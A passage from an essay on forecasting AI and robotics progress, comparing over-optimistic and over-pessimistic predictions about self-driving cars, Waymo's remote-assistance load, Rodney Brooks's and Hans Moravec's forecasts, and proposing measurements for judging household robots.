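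Self-driving cars provide a way to check both conclusions against history. In the mid-2010s several companies had cars that could drive themselves impressively in demonstrations, and people made confident forecasts. Understanding AI and Mitchell have collected some of them:

| Year | Who | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | To make it unnecessary for his 11-year-old son to get a driving licence |
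| 2016 | Ford | To mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021 |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, president of Lyft | Driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years |
| 2016 | Business Insider | 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk | More than a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year |

None of this happened on time, and most of it still hasn't. Urmson's son would now be about 22. Understanding AI points out that nobody can yet buy a fully self-driving car. The forecasters had seen cars drive themselves on real roads but underestimated how many rare situations a car would have to handle and how long it would take to set up a service around it.

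Concluding from these failures that driverless cars were a dead end would have been just as wrong. In January 2024, after authorities had ordered some robotaxis off the streets, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated". By September 2026, Google's project, now called Waymo, was giving about 1.53 million driverless rides a month in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

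Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that the service operated in 14 cities at the start of that month. Understanding AI counted 11 at about the same time, probably because it left out the three that had just opened.

Passengers can't see all the work that keeps these cars moving. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California between July and September, about four times per 100 rides. The cars also drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes an app through which Waymo pays people around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a customer left open.

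A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed some of this hidden support. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo said it would update the cars to act more decisively in a power cut.

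The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins have written that robot manipulation now feels like self-driving did in 2015. If robots took equally long, they would reach Waymo's present position in about 2037, which is a useful service in a limited number of places, with people helping remotely. But one comparison is a weak basis for a date. Driving is a single task on roads built to common rules, while a household robot would need many skills and no two homes are alike. But a household robot's mistakes are generally less likely to kill someone, so its developers may be able to put it to work before it is as reliable as a self-driving car.

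### Forecasters who were wrong in both directions

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robotics and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) explains that hype had led people to expect, for example, that truck drivers' jobs were about to disappear.

In his 2026 scorecard, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. He had correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that the key paper behind it already existed, but he did not foresee that the next big thing would be large language models. He also did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches. The total number of launches rose from 46 when he made his predictions to 582 eight years later.

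In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a period in which funding and confidence collapse, might be "just around the corner". That looks too pessimistic, because by September 2025 he was complaining about investors pouring money into humanoids, and AI models have since made the gains in mathematics described above.

Brooks also grades his own predictions. In many of them he says only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he can't be wrong if it happens late or never. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened sooner than he predicted but still depend on people behind the scenes. The distinction is fair, as the power cut showed, but it also lets him avoid grading some predictions as too pessimistic. His newest predictions will be easier to judge. He expects that deployed robot hands will still be "pathetic"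 compared with human hands after 2036, and that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be near people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems.

Hans Moravec's forecasts were sometimes far too optimistic and sometimes far too pessimistic. In *Mind Children* he estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second, and he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2030. In 2017, a graphics card costing about $700 could already do more than ten trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, though a card isn't a complete computer.

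Moravec was much too optimistic about what robots would do with computing power. In a 1999 Scientific American article, he expected that person-sized mobile robots would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish by 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners arrived before then, but they were small discs that could only vacuum. Taking out the rubbish is still on Holson's list of challenges for robots, sixteen years after Moravec's date. In *Mind Children*, Moravec also forecast that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, which would be by 2038.

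Sceptics have misjudged particular tasks too. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was hostile to Dreyfus, but if he reported the argument fairly, Dreyfus was wrong, because engineers had built a robot that played ping-pong by the late 1980s. Epoch AI warned on its website that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades, but models had solved all of them within fifteen months.

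In these cases, people who had seen a promising prototype tended to expect widespread use too soon, while people who had seen machines fail at a task tended to expect the failures to last longer than they did. A handful of memorable forecasts can't prove a general rule, but they are a reason to ask separately when a machine will first be able to do something and when it will do it reliably in ordinary places.

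### Evidence that would help

Better robots would bring AI closer to meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition only if models learned something from them that was useful for desk work. For definitions that include physical work, some measurements would be much more informative than more videos of robots standing up.

One measure is how much new engineering a robot needs to learn each new task. A developer could publish the hours people spent on the first, tenth and hundredth task, including time for collecting data, setting up the scene and repairing the robot. If the hours fell, that would suggest the earlier work was carrying over. Somebody outside the company should choose the tasks, because a developer could otherwise pick a hundredth task that closely resembles the ninety-ninth.

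Researchers could also measure success in places the robot has never seen. Here the number of places matters more than the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in each of 20 randomly chosen homes, the results would still be consistent with failure in up to 14% of homes, by the same calculation as for HoST's 20 trials.

The third measurement is how long a robot can work without human help. Waymo's figures come to one remote intervention about every 200 miles. For a robot that needs m minutes of help every T hours, the number that one person can look after is at most

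60 × T / m

If each robot needs three minutes of help every hour, one person can supervise 20. If it needs the same help once every ten hours, that person can supervise 200. The practical limit would be lower, because the robots won't need help at evenly spaced times, and a power cut or a confusing software update could leave all 200 needing it at once.
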